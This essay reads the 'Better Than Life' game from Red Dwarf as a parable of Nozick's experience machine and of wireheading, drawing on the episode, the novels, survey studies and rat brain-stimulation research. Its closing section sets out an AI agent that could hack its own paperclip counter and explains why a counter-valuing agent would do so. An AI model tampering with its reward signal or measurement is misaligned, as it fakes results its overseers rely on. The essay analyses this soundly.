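# Red Dwarf's "Better Than Life" game as a parable of wireheading and the experience machine

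## The game in the 1988 episode and in the novels

"Better Than Life" is a fictional video game in *Red Dwarf*, the BBC science fiction comedy created by Rob Grant and Doug Naylor. The game connects to players' brains, detects their desires and makes those desires seem to come true. It first appeared in an episode of the same name, which BBC2 broadcast on 13 September 1988. Grant and Naylor, under the joint pen name Grant Naylor, later reworked it for two novels, *Red Dwarf: Infinity Welcomes Careful Drivers* (1989) and *Better Than Life* (1990). People tend to remember the novels' version, in which the players' bodies waste away while they play.

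The game looks like a parable because it resembles two ideas, the experience machine and wireheading. The experience machine is the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives a person any experiences they want while they float in a tank. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, so that reward comes without the things it normally follows. In artificial intelligence, the word also covers an agent seizing control of its own reward signal. How well either idea fits depends a good deal on the version of the game, because Grant and Naylor changed the rules between the episode and the novels.

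The series takes place three million years in the future, on a mining ship far from Earth. Dave Lister, the lowest-ranking crew member, is the last human being alive. Arnold Rimmer, his bunkmate and immediate superior, died in the radiation leak that killed everybody else and carries on as a hologram, a projection of light that can't touch anything. The Cat is a vain humanoid whose distant ancestor was Lister's pet. Kryten is a service robot with a passion for cleaning. Holly, the ship's computer, appears as a face on a screen. There is nobody else to talk to, so the reality the players would give up for the game is much bleaker than most viewers' own.

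### The episode

A post pod catches up with the ship three million years late, and the mail includes some "total immersion video games". In Smith's full transcript, *RED DWARF Series II Episode 2, "Better Than Life"*, Lister tells Rimmer that electrodes go into the frontal lobes and the hypothalamus, so that players feel they are really there. The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain involved in hunger, thirst and sex. A device meant only to fake sights and sounds would probably target other parts of the brain, but Lister doesn't explain the placement.

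Rimmer turns down the first invitation to play. He has just learned from a letter that his father, whom he hated but whose approval he wanted, is dead. He tells Lister he had hoped his father would say "well done" to him just once. Rimmer becomes interested when a newsreader on an old tape describes "Better Than Life" as a game that can detect all your desires and fantasies and make them come true. He, Lister and the Cat (Kryten is not in this episode) put on helmets, press the electrodes into their heads, and walk through two sets of doors onto a beach.

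The players know throughout that they are in a game. A guide welcomes them to it by name and tells them there is a restaurant a couple of miles away, which they can reach any way they like. Lister concentrates and a Harley-Davidson appears. Rimmer concentrates and gets a Reliant Robin, a cheap and often mocked British three-wheeler. He tells himself he is thinking too small, and it becomes a Jaguar. The players get these things by deliberately wishing for them, but other things arrive that nobody has asked for. A captain hails Rimmer as an admiral, Rimmer says there must be some mistake, and a moment later he is wearing the uniform. Rimmer, who is a hologram, also finds that he can touch things again, including Yvonne McGruder, a woman from his past whom he has summoned into the passenger seat.

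The three players share one world, and one player's wish can affect another. Rimmer's father walks into the officers' party, stammers through what sounds like the start of the praise Rimmer has longed for, and then calls him "a total smeghead", an insult the show invented. Rimmer protests that this isn't his fantasy. The Cat walks in, says the fantasy is his own, and takes Rimmer's cigar.

After that, Rimmer's own mind spoils the game. Lister and the Cat are on a golf course when he drives up in a small, overloaded car with McGruder, his pregnant wife. She made him marry her that morning, and by the afternoon they had seven children and a mortgage. "My brain's rebelled," he tells them. "It just won't accept nice things happening to me." A taxman arrives to collect eighteen thousand, more than double the real bill that had come by post. Lister offers to pay, but finds that Rimmer has fantasised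 Lister's money away too. A tarantula climbs Rimmer's trouser leg because that is his greatest fear. Lister tells him to close his eyes and wish it away, but he can't. In the next scene all of them, with Holly on his monitor, are up to their necks in sand with jam on their faces, waiting for killer ants.

The crew then appear to be back in the mail room, taking off their helmets. Lister and the Cat are insulting Rimmer when Lister finds one more letter. According to the letter, a computer error had concealed that Rimmer passed his astronavigation exam with honours, and he is now a navigation officer. He salutes, and the taxman steps out of a cupboard with a hammer. Lister's last line is "Oh no, we're still in the game!" The hammer then hits Rimmer's thumb, and the picture freezes under the caption GAME OVER. In the notes to his transcript, Smith wonders when the crew did get out, which the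 episode leaves unclear.

The episode leaves out everything that would make the game sinister. Nobody goes hungry or loses track of the years, and nobody prefers the fantasy enough to refuse to return to the ship, because by the time they might face that choice the fantasy has turned unpleasant, with ants. *Back to Reality*, a student's post on a University of Edinburgh course blog, treats the technology as "just a game" that falls apart only because of Rimmer's psychological problems. That seems right for the episode, which gives no sign that anything would have gone wrong for three contented players.

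### The novels

In *Infinity Welcomes Careful Drivers*, Grant and Naylor hide the game from the reader as well as from the players, none of whom remembers putting on a headset. The crew repair a second ship with a faster drive, fly home to Earth, and get a heroes' welcome. Lister settles in a copy of Bedford Falls, the small town in Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, with a descendant of Kristine Kochanski, the woman he loved aboard ship, and their twin sons. Rimmer marries a supermodel and runs a business empire whose inventions include a solid body for himself and a time machine, which lets him have Napoleon and Julius Caesar as guests. The Cat has a palace in Denmark with a moat of milk.

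These wishes run deeper than a motorbike on a beach. The Wertzone's *Better Than Life by Rob Grant & Doug Naylor* (2011), a review of the second novel, emphasizes the contrast between Rimmer's jets and supermodels and Lister's fantasy of an enjoyable job and a loving family in a happy community. Fantasy Book Review's *Top 100 Fantasy Books Of All Time* calls Lister's family life sickly sweet and says it surprises even Lister, who hadn't known he wanted it. In the novels, the game builds a world from desires the players may never have put into words.

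Lister learns that he is in the game from messages that appear on his arm. He tells Rimmer in the middle of one of Rimmer's enormous parties, and Rimmer is mostly embarrassed: "The innards of his psyche were there for all to see." Flap Jack quotes this line in *Revisions Timetable* while comparing the printed and audio editions of the novel. Lister and Rimmer find the Cat, and Kryten turns up inside the game and explains how they came to be playing and how to stop. When Lister asks where the exits are, Kryten answers, in a passage Flap Jack also quotes, that it's his fantasy and "they're wherever you want them to be." A player only has to imagine a way out and go through it.

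Imagining an exit sounds easy, but Kryten's attempt shows the difficulty. New Escapologist's *Imagine an Exit* (2026), a short notice on Rob Grant's death, quotes the passage from the second novel. Kryten, who entered the game as a rescuer, imagines his gateway without trouble, but as he is about to pass under a pink neon "Exit" sign, a cafeteria appears. The Wertzone lists Kryten's paradise as mountains of washing-up, so the cafeteria was probably full of dirty dishes. The exit is always available, but a player has to want it more than whatever the game puts next to it, and the game has access to everything the player wants.

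Lister faces the same catch on the last page of the first novel. He knows by now that the town isn't real and that the game is killing him. According to the closing lines, which a reader quotes on Goodreads' *Better than Life* page, he asks himself what harm one more day could do, turns from the "dissolving exit", and walks up the drive to his house, because he can't leave his family on Christmas Eve. The book ends by saying that "in Bedford Falls it was always Christmas Eve". Lister puts off leaving by one night; he doesn't decide, at least not in those terms, that a false life with Kochanski is better than a true one without her. But because it is always Christmas Eve there, he will have the same reason to stay the next night.

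By the second novel, Lister's postponement of leaving the game has become a refusal. *DwarfCast 119* (2020), a podcast about the book, drew comments about this on the fan site Ganymede & Titan. One commenter complains that Lister chooses to die in his fantasy rather than return to reality and live, and is furious with Rimmer for getting in the way. Another replies that Lister has been out of suspended animation for only a few months and has very little to come back to. They disagree about whether this makes him a weaker character than he is on television, but neither doubts that he would have stayed.

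Rimmer gets everybody out, at first unintentionally. His self-loathing, which had given him a splendid life, now destroys it. His company collapses on his wedding day, a bailiff repossesses his body, and he passes through prison as a sound wave, then ends up in the body of a woman whom two violent criminals force into prostitution. He remembers Kryten's rule, pictures an archway, and runs through it, but bounces back. He concludes that the four of them must leave together and sets out to find the others. His subconscious wrecks each paradise he enters. Lister wants to leave only after Rimmer arrives in Bedford Falls in a juggernaut, which destroys the town, and Lister's wife leaves with the boys.

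Plot summaries overstate how certain it is that the four must leave together. Rimmer infers this rule from the idea that they all joined at the same time. But Kryten came in later to fetch them, and the publisher's description on Audible's *Red Dwarf* audiobook page has the crew entering "one by one" to rescue each other. One commenter at Ganymede & Titan rejects the rule for these reasons, adds that the first novel gives each player his own exit, and suggests that Rimmer bounced back because part of him wanted to fetch his friends first. Another likes the rule because it is what one would expect of a product built to keep its customers. On either reading, the exit responds to what the player wants underneath, whatever he says he wants.

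The second novel also has a false exit. In chapter 18 of its first part, Lister is back in his quarters on the ship with, as Flap Jack notes, a quite superb cup of espresso. A reader commenting under Ganymede & Titan's *DwarfCast 127* remembers that Lister works out he is still in the game because everything is suspiciously perfect, and that somebody then materialises in the room. When the crew do escape, the game's creator appears and tells them that by quitting they have, in effect, won, and have earned a free replay.

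Back on the ship, almost two years have gone by. Lister and the Cat are close to starvation, and their muscles have wasted so badly that they have to recover in the medical unit. Rimmer and Kryten are unharmed because they have no flesh to waste away. One of the Goodreads reviewers adds that pulling players out by force kills them, which would explain why Kryten had to go in after his friends instead of just removing their headsets. Another mentions that the game is illegal and reasonably points out that a drip would have kept the players fed.

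Popular accounts often conflate the two versions. WhatCulture's *10 Red Dwarf Fates Worse Than Death* attributes to both the episode and the novel a game whose addicts starve while they enjoy a perfect life, but no one starves in the episode. A Goodreads reviewer noticed that the novel changes all the rules of the game, and that Grant and Naylor include an explanation of why it can't work as it did on television.

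| | The episode (1988) | The novels (1989, 1990) |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Lister, Rimmer, the Cat | The same three, then Kryten |
| Do they know it is a game? | Yes, until the false exit | No; they forget that they entered |
| Where the fantasy comes from | Mostly deliberate wishes, plus whatever Rimmer dreads | Desires the players may not know they have |
| Way out | None that works on screen | Imagine an exit and want to take it; Rimmer concludes that all four must want it together |
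| False exit | Yes, as the closing joke | Yes, in Lister's quarters |
| Harm to the body | None | Near starvation and wasted muscles after almost two years |
| Effect of Rimmer's mind | Spoils everyone's fun | Spoils everyone's fun and saves two lives |

The familiar parable, in which people get everything they want and die of it, depends on the novels. The episode alone tells a different and odder story, about a machine that gives a man what his mind produces when he wanted something nicer.

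### The authors, and the missing commentary

In a 1992 interview with the Red Dwarf Smegazine, the show's official magazine, Grant and Naylor both said yes when asked whether they wished they had made the books' changes on television. Asked if the novels were the definitive version, Grant called them "the sort of proper epic", though Naylor said there are always bits you can't reproduce in a book. They were talking about the novels in general, not this game, but their answers are some reason to give the novels' fatal version more weight where it conflicts with the episode.

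Neither man seems to have explained in print where the idea came from, or whether he had Nozick or any brain research in mind. The available accounts of the episode suggest a more practical motive. Looking back over the first series, the writers felt they needed to fill in Rimmer's background, so they wrote in his family, including his father. A game that makes a character's inner life visible is useful for that. They were also clearly interested in tampering with what people perceive. Dirty Feed's *I alter people's perception of reality* (2021) traces this interest from their first solo writing credit, a sketch about a "Dr. Hypnosis" that Radio 4 broadcast in March 1981, through several later *Red Dwarf* episodes. According to the Smegazine's short comic biography, they studied psychology at Liverpool University before dropping out to write. Psychology students of that period could easily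 have come across the famous experiments with electrodes in rats' brains, and Lister's line about the hypothalamus is suggestive, but a connection is only a guess.

Nobody appears to have compared the game with Nozick's experience machine or with wireheading in print, and no paper or prominent forum post in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, seems to argue from it. This is a little surprising, because writers on virtual worlds frequently invoke Nozick, as Gualeni (2017) observes in *The Experience Machine*. Philosophy Now's *Total Recall* compares that film, about a man who buys false memories of being a spy, with Nozick's machine at length. *Red Dwarf* tends to be discussed in other contexts. SF Encyclopedia's *Naylor, Doug* lists the second novel as an early example of a story about someone trapped in a video game, and Motherboard's *Decades Before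 Oculus Rift, Red Dwarf Showed Me the Possibilities* presents the episode as anticipating virtual reality headsets.

Ordinary readers have come closer. One on Goodreads calls the second novel an in-depth look at the dangers of having "whatever we want, whenever we want". Another is reminded of a housemate who played the online game Ultima Online so constantly that his fiancée left him. Neither mentions philosophy or AI. Reading "Better Than Life" as an experience machine or as wireheading is therefore a new analysis of the story and can't rely on an established tradition of citing it.

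## The game as Nozick's experience machine

Nozick (1974) describes the experience machine in a few paragraphs of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a book mostly about politics. He asks the reader to imagine "superduper neuropsychologists" who can stimulate a person's brain so that he thinks and feels he is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while he floats in a tank with electrodes on his brain. Nozick then asks whether the person should plug into the machine for life.

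Nozick then removes the easy reasons for refusing. Somebody who fears missing out can choose from a library of experiences that businesses have compiled by studying other people's lives. Every two years he leaves the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the experiences for the next two. Inside, he won't know that he is in a tank. Other people can plug in too, so he needn't stay out to look after them. In a second version, from *The Examined Life* (1989), the user goes in for the rest of his life, the providers are friendly aliens, and a random device can supply some uncertainty. Nozick specifies there that he is asking whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tied for best, not whether it would be better than torture or some other dire alternative.

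The target is hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person. Nozick doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. If hedonism is true, a life with more pleasure is always better for the person living it than a life with less.
2. Life in the machine would contain more pleasure than the lives most people have now.
3. So if hedonism is true, most people would be better off in the machine.
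4. Most people would not be better off in the machine.
5. So hedonism is false.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 4. Nozick supports it by asking us to imagine the machine and realise we wouldn't use it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Buscicchi points out that this can't be a proof, since most people value wealth and it doesn't follow that everyone ought to. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about living in reality, and the best explanation is that living in reality is good for them. This version gets weaker if somebody finds another explanation for why people refuse the machine.

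Nozick gives three reasons for refusing. We want to do certain things, and the feeling of doing them isn't enough. We want to be a certain sort of person, but somebody who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, and plugging in is "a kind of suicide". We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. Nozick also imagines other machines that would satisfy some of these desires, including a transformation machine that turns the user into any sort of person he would like to be. He is most disturbed by something all the machines share, "their living of our lives for us".

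### Where the game fits

Players of "Better Than Life" don't choose their experiences in advance, as Nozick's user does. This avoids one objection to Nozick's machine. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross 2022), a student essay, quotes a puzzle that the philosopher Felipe De Brigard heard when he put the thought experiment to students, which is that a person who loves surprises will spoil them by programming them all himself. The game can surprise a player with his own wishes, as it surprises Lister with a family. But premise 2 is plausible for Nozick's machine because the user has approved his experiences, whereas a player gets whatever is in his mind, which in Rimmer's case includes a tarantula. Premise 2 holds for Lister and the Cat, but Rimmer wouldn't benefit much from an experience machine unless he used the transformation machine first.

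The novels follow Nozick closely on memory. Gualeni points out that a person must know about the machine to choose it, then forget it to believe in what follows, so the device needs a "memory suppressor". The novels' game evidently has one. The episode's game doesn't, and its players treat it as entertainment for a limited time, much as Gualeni expects people would treat a machine they could remember entering. Lister is harder to classify because by the end of the first novel he knows he is in the game and stays anyway. He has lost everybody, and Gualeni allows that depression or loss might lead someone to seek longer relief in a world they knew to be artificial.

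Players can also act in ways that Nozick's user can't. In 1989 Nozick wrote that a person on the machine probably wouldn't make any choices, and certainly not free ones. In the novels, Rimmer goes looking for the others, and Lister stands in front of an exit and turns back. A person in Nozick's tank couldn't make Lister's decision, because he wouldn't know that leaving was an option.

Users of Nozick's original machine may all be plugged in, but each has a separate illusion. Nozick later considered a version in which everyone gets a matching piece of the same illusion, and he thought it less objectionable but still objectionable. The game is close to that version, since Lister, Rimmer and the Cat really do meet and annoy each other inside it. However, Lister stays for his wife and sons, whom the game has invented, and the real people end up getting him out.

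The exits also differ. Nozick's 1974 version lets the user out every two years to think about what comes next with a clear head. According to Buscicchi, 9 percent of those who refused the machine in one survey said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". Lister never gets such a break, so he has to make up his mind inside the game, within sight of his own house.

### Chalmers and the reality of Bedford Falls

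Nozick assumes that the user gives up reality in exchange for pleasure. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this assumption in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that virtual realities are genuine realities. He holds that the objects in them are real digital objects made of bits, that what happens in them really happens, and that a person can in principle lead a fully meaningful life there. If he is right, moving into a virtual world may be more like emigrating than taking a drug.

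An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine applies this view to Nozick's machine. Good simulations copy the causal structure of the physical world, so that balls bounce and bricks break windows. Structuralists, who think such structure is all there is to being an object, should then consider the virtual ball as real as the physical one. The essay then objects that the causation is only apparent. When Jerry hits Tom in a cartoon and a lump appears on Tom's head, the blow doesn't cause the lump, because the animator drew both. In virtual reality, the software that generates the images plays the same role as the animator.

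That objection may be too strong for ordinary virtual worlds, where the software follows rules that nobody can change on a whim. It applies better to "Better Than Life", where a motorbike appears because Lister wants one, and even the calendar doesn't work in Bedford Falls. A world that changes to fit the player's wishes has little of the stable structure that the argument from causation needs, though Chalmers could still say that the motorbike is a real digital object.

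Even without Chalmers's argument, an interactive game with four players avoids some of the problems that worried Nozick. None of the players is an indeterminate blob. The Cat is as vain as ever, and Rimmer's character is so visible that he is embarrassed to have visitors. The game does little to test anyone's virtues. Lister is a good father to boys who exist to make him happy, which doesn't show how he would manage with real ones, but he plainly still has a definite character.

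The game only partly satisfies the wish to do things, rather than just feel as if one were doing them. Kryten goes in to help his friends, who are real people, so he is actually doing something. Whether Lister does anything when he brings up his sons depends on whether the sons are people. Chalmers expects that good enough simulations may one day contain simulated people with simulated brains, so it isn't absurd to think they could be, but the novels treat the boys as part of the fantasy.

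Nozick's point about a deeper reality applies more strongly to the game than to most virtual worlds. A simulated planet could hold things that none of its inhabitants had thought of, but Bedford Falls contains little that isn't already in Lister's mind. He can find out there that he wants a family, which is worth knowing, and Nozick conceded in 1989 that a temporary stay in the machine might teach a person something useful for his actual life. But Lister can't learn much there about anything except himself.

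### Learning that one is already inside

One large difference from Nozick's thought experiment is that nobody in either version of the story faces his question before entering the game. In the episode, the players are trying out something that came in the post, and in the novels they can't remember starting. The question arises when Lister learns that he is already inside and has to decide whether to leave. According to Buscicchi, Adam Kolber proposed this reversed case in 1994, and De Brigard later put it to students.

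De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked 72 students, in three groups of 24, to imagine that a Mr Smith rings their doorbell one Saturday morning. He tells them that they were plugged into an experience machine by mistake and that everything they have ever experienced came from a program. They can return to their real life, or stay and have him remove their memory of the conversation. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the students had no previous exposure to philosophy. When Mr Smith said nothing about their real life, 54 percent wanted to return to it. The figure was 13 percent when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and 50 percent when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

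The Monaco result is surprising because most people should have chosen the Monaco life if they cared mainly about reality, or even mainly about pleasure. De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's present situation because it is the present one. On his account, people don't want to abandon the life they have been living, whether real or virtual, which would also explain why they refuse Nozick's machine. He tested the idea by adding a line to the first version saying that life outside was not at all like the life they knew. The share who stayed rose from 46 to 59 percent.

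Status quo bias is well established. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10 percent swapped when given the chance. Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four of the original status quo experiments with several hundred Americans and found strong support in three. But it is less clear how much of De Brigard's result the bias explains. With 24 people in a group, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and the gap between 54 percent and half is a single student. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that anyone who leaves the machine loses everyone he knows, which is a good reason to stay rather than a bias.

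The prison result calls for even more caution. Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that we would expect it from people who value both reality and pleasure but don't think reality is worth a life in prison. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure matters, so evidence that people give pleasure a lot of weight doesn't support it.

Later researchers tried to separate these influences. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original question to 79 first-year students, and 84 percent refused the machine. He then wrote a version in which a stranger called Boris has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all the best parts in the machine. This time about 55 percent said Boris should choose the machine, an increase of about 40 percentage points. In slides for a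 talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes only 12 of those points to removing the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to clearing away irrelevant worries, such as whether the machine would work.

Rowland changed the Boris story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. Buscicchi complains that Rowland offered no option for "equally good", but Rowland had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Buscicchi's better objection is that Boris loses no happiness by living in reality, so anybody who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it.

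Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven changed the machine instead. In their 2018 study, 29 percent of participants said they would enter an experience machine, 53 percent would take an experience pill, and 89 percent would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. A dislike of tanks and electrodes could explain the difference, but the figures are also compatible with Nozick's view. Buscicchi notes that the experience pill changes how a person feels but not how they perceive the world, so someone who takes it gives up much less contact with reality. The popularity of the functioning pill fits too, since it would help people with the life they already had.

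De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, repeats his case for status quo bias, adds risk aversion as another influence, and points to people who find meaning in online worlds such as Second Life. The surveys as a whole seem to show that a refusal to plug in is poor evidence for premise 4, because too many other things affect it. This is a more modest conclusion than his title suggests, because the surveys don't show that people are indifferent to reality.

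### Lister at the exit

At the end of the first novel, Lister is in nearly the same position as De Brigard's students. Bedford Falls is the life he has been living, so status quo bias should incline him to keep it. He asks what harm one more day could do, which is a common way of leaving things as they are. But Mr Smith offers to wipe the students' memories, whereas Lister has to go back to his family knowing they aren't real. Unlike the students, he also remembers another life, on the ship, so it isn't obvious which life should count as the status quo.

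Lister remembers a nearly empty ship with Rimmer on it, which is also much closer to the prison than to Monaco. Seven out of eight students in the prison group chose to stay in the machine. Weijers's 2018 slides contain a survey that comes even closer to Lister's situation. Of 140 Americans, 42 percent thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine built for one. Another 101 people read the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and that they would never be in contact with them again. Of these, 68 percent would accept. Lister is similarly cut off, because his family and friends have been dead for three million years.

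Lister's decision to stay is therefore understandable even if he isn't weak. It also does little damage to Nozick's argument, which had set dire alternatives aside. Nozick held that connection with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", so he could accept that Lister wants to stay and still say he is wrong to do so. Some readers evidently agree. The fan who was furious that Lister would choose to die in a fantasy had roughly the reaction that Nozick's argument relies on.

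Lister's eventual departure doesn't settle whether pleasure or status quo bias kept him in the game, because he wants to leave only once the town and the family are gone. A hedonist would leave then because the pleasure had stopped, and a man with status quo bias would leave because there was no longer a status quo to keep. Lister never seems to be motivated by contact with reality, which Nozick thought we want.

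It would still be a mistake to call Lister a hedonist. Nozick says that a man takes pleasure in his loving family because he thinks they love him and wants that to be true. On the last page, Lister knows that it isn't true but goes in to them anyway, perhaps because he can avoid thinking about it for one evening. He tells himself that he can't leave his family at Christmas. When Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, put versions of the thought experiment to professional philosophers, one who refused the machine wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Buscicchi says this respondent failed to follow the instructions, since Nozick had said that nobody would need looking after. Lister stays in the game because he makes the same mistake, if it is one.

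## The game as wireheading

Wireheading offers the cruder explanation that Lister stays because the game controls his brain. The idea goes back to an accident at McGill University in Montreal in late 1953. The psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner meant to study a part of the rat's midbrain that controls sleep, but in one animal the electrode missed its target. Olds described what followed in a 1956 magazine article, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces. The two researchers gave this rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept going back. They could soon steer it almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. Then they starved it for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms and the stimulation halfway down the right one. The rat always stopped halfway and never went on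 to the food.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let 15 rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. The current was available for a total of six to twelve hours and switched off for one or two, and the experimenters recorded whether each rat pressed the lever at least once in every 30 seconds. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that those four responded 75 to 92 percent of the time with the current on and 6 to 21 percent with it off. Three rats with electrodes elsewhere never responded with the current on but sometimes did with it off, so stimulation at those sites seems to be a punishment. The paper, quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, describes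 the control this reward gives over an animal as "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in earlier animal experiments.

Rats pressed even more often with electrodes in other parts of the brain. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported rates of up to 7,000 presses an hour, each for at most half a second of stimulation. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats running for stimulation tolerated far more painful foot shocks than rats running for food after a day without eating.

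Some rats did get enough stimulation. One with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times whether it had an hour a day or the whole day. Olds saw no such limit with electrodes in the hypothalamus, one of the two places where Lister says the game's electrodes go.

Rats that neglect food for electrical stimulation can still be hungry but prefer the stimulation lever. In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) tested whether the current made rats feel full. They gave 16 rats one half-hour session a day in which to drink, with one lever for water and another for stimulation. Eight rats almost entirely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected food when the test was repeated with it. Rossi and Stutz then switched off the stimulation lever and automatically gave each rat the same pattern of stimulation it had earlier given itself. The rats went on eating and drinking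 while they received it.

Not every rat with an electrode in its brain starves. Half of the rats in that experiment looked after themselves, and the eight that didn't all had electrodes in or near one bundle of fibres, the medial forebrain bundle. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making than Food Reward*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) offered rats a choice between stimulation and sugar pellets, and the rats either preferred the sugar or had no preference. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) describes rats whose medial forebrain bundle was stimulated continuously for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within three weeks and then rose. The paper presents this as refuting the old idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. That seems too strong,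 because these rats never had to choose between pressing for stimulation and eating, and Rossi and Stutz had already found that stimulation does little harm to appetite when rats receive it without having to press for it.

### Niven's wirehead

The science fiction writer Larry Niven imagined people with the same problem as the rats and coined the word "wirehead" for them. His novella *Death by Ecstasy* first appeared in *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers". Owen Jennison, a man from the asteroid belt, is found dead in a locked apartment in Los Angeles with a transformer plugged into the back of his head. He apparently starved while the current ran through his pleasure centre. The investigator, Gil Hamilton, is an old friend and refuses to believe that Jennison would do this to himself. In Niven's other stories of the same future, wireheading is the most addictive habit known, and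 wireheads usually die because they stop looking after themselves.

The novels' version of "Better Than Life" has a lot in common with this. The players have electrodes in their brains, they don't leave when they could, and Lister and the Cat nearly starve. By the end of the first book, Lister even knows the game is killing him. A rat presumably doesn't know what 26 hours at a lever will do to it, so in this respect Lister is a better example of a wirehead than the rats.

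Before he finds out, though, he isn't neglecting his body the way the rats did. The rats were hungry and had food within reach. Lister presumably eats his dinners in Bedford Falls and feels full, an explanation Rossi and Stutz ruled out for their rats. He starts to resemble them only when the messages appear on his arm and he has to weigh his real body against staying in Bedford Falls.

### Reward with a story attached

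A more basic difference is that a rat at the lever gets the reward without any appearance of food, sex or success. Jennison would likewise have got the same reward from his transformer, which Niven calls a droud, whatever he cared about. "Better Than Life" gives its players the appearance of getting what they want, and any pleasure comes from that. If the game worked like a droud, it would not need to simulate Bedford Falls.

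Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considers both kinds of device in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He also says he wouldn't enter a holodeck, the simulated environment in *Star Trek*, even if he could take a pill to forget doing so. The joy pill resembles the wire, and the holodeck resembles the game. His reason for refusing is much the same in both cases, since he wants a real discovery as well as somebody to enjoy it.

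A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay doubts that the joy pill would work at all, because the person taking it would look for the accomplishment behind the joy and find none. This objection supports the wireheading reading. If people can't stay pleased for long without something to be pleased about, a device for keeping them pleased has to supply it. On this view, the game is a more sophisticated wire, and Rimmer's business empire and Lister's sons are how it keeps the two men pleased.

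But pleasure alone doesn't explain why the story matters to Lister. He stays for his wife and his boys, and someone who wanted only the good feeling should be willing to swap them for anything else that produced as much of it. The novels never offer him that swap, but it's hard to imagine him accepting it.

### Wanting and liking

Even the rats may not have kept pressing the lever for pleasure. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain", but they measured only lever pressing. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later divided "reward" into wanting, the pull towards something, and liking, the pleasure of having it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other, won't go and get food, but they still lick their lips when somebody puts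 sugar on their tongues. Animals with extra dopamine work harder for a sweet reward without showing more signs of enjoying it.

Dopamine neurons also play a crucial role in self-stimulation, according to the 2022 review *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. So a rat may press 2,000 times an hour because it badly wants the next shock, even if it didn't much enjoy the last one. The few reports from people suggest that the stimulation can also be pleasurable. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the 1960s, mentions patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes as treatment. Some felt "extreme euphoria", and several others said they wanted to marry the investigator.

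The players of "Better Than Life" are all ready to leave once they stop enjoying it. Rimmer looks for a way out when his fantasy goes bad, and Lister is ready to go once his town is in ruins. If wanting alone held them, they would stay anyway, so this suggests that they play mainly because they like it. The evidence isn't decisive, because rats also give up quickly. When Olds turned off the current, his first lever-pressing rat tried about seven more times and went to sleep.

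Kryten is a better example of wanting. He has come to rescue the others and has decided to leave, and the exit is in front of him when the cafeteria appears. Similarly, Olds's rat would start pressing again after a single free shock. But Kryten also loves cleaning, so he would probably have enjoyed the washing-up, and we can't tell from the cafeteria episode whether wanting or enjoyment stopped him. Lister's one more day, within sight of his own front door, is ambiguous in the same way.

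### The agent and its counter

In artificial intelligence, wireheading doesn't require pleasure. Suppose an agent makes 100 paperclips a day, and a counter records the total. One morning the agent discovers that it could instead spend the day hacking the counter to show the highest number possible.

| What the agent does | Paperclips made | Counter shows |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps working | 100 | 100 |
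| Resets the counter | 0 | 999,999 |

The agent predicts all four numbers correctly, so nothing is deceiving it. Its choice depends on which column it uses to judge the outcome. If it cares about paperclips, resetting the counter is worth 0 and working is worth 100, so it goes back to work. If it cares about the counter, resetting is worth 999,999, so it resets the counter instead of making another paperclip. Being more intelligent doesn't help, since a smarter agent that cares about the counter will only find a better way to tamper with it.

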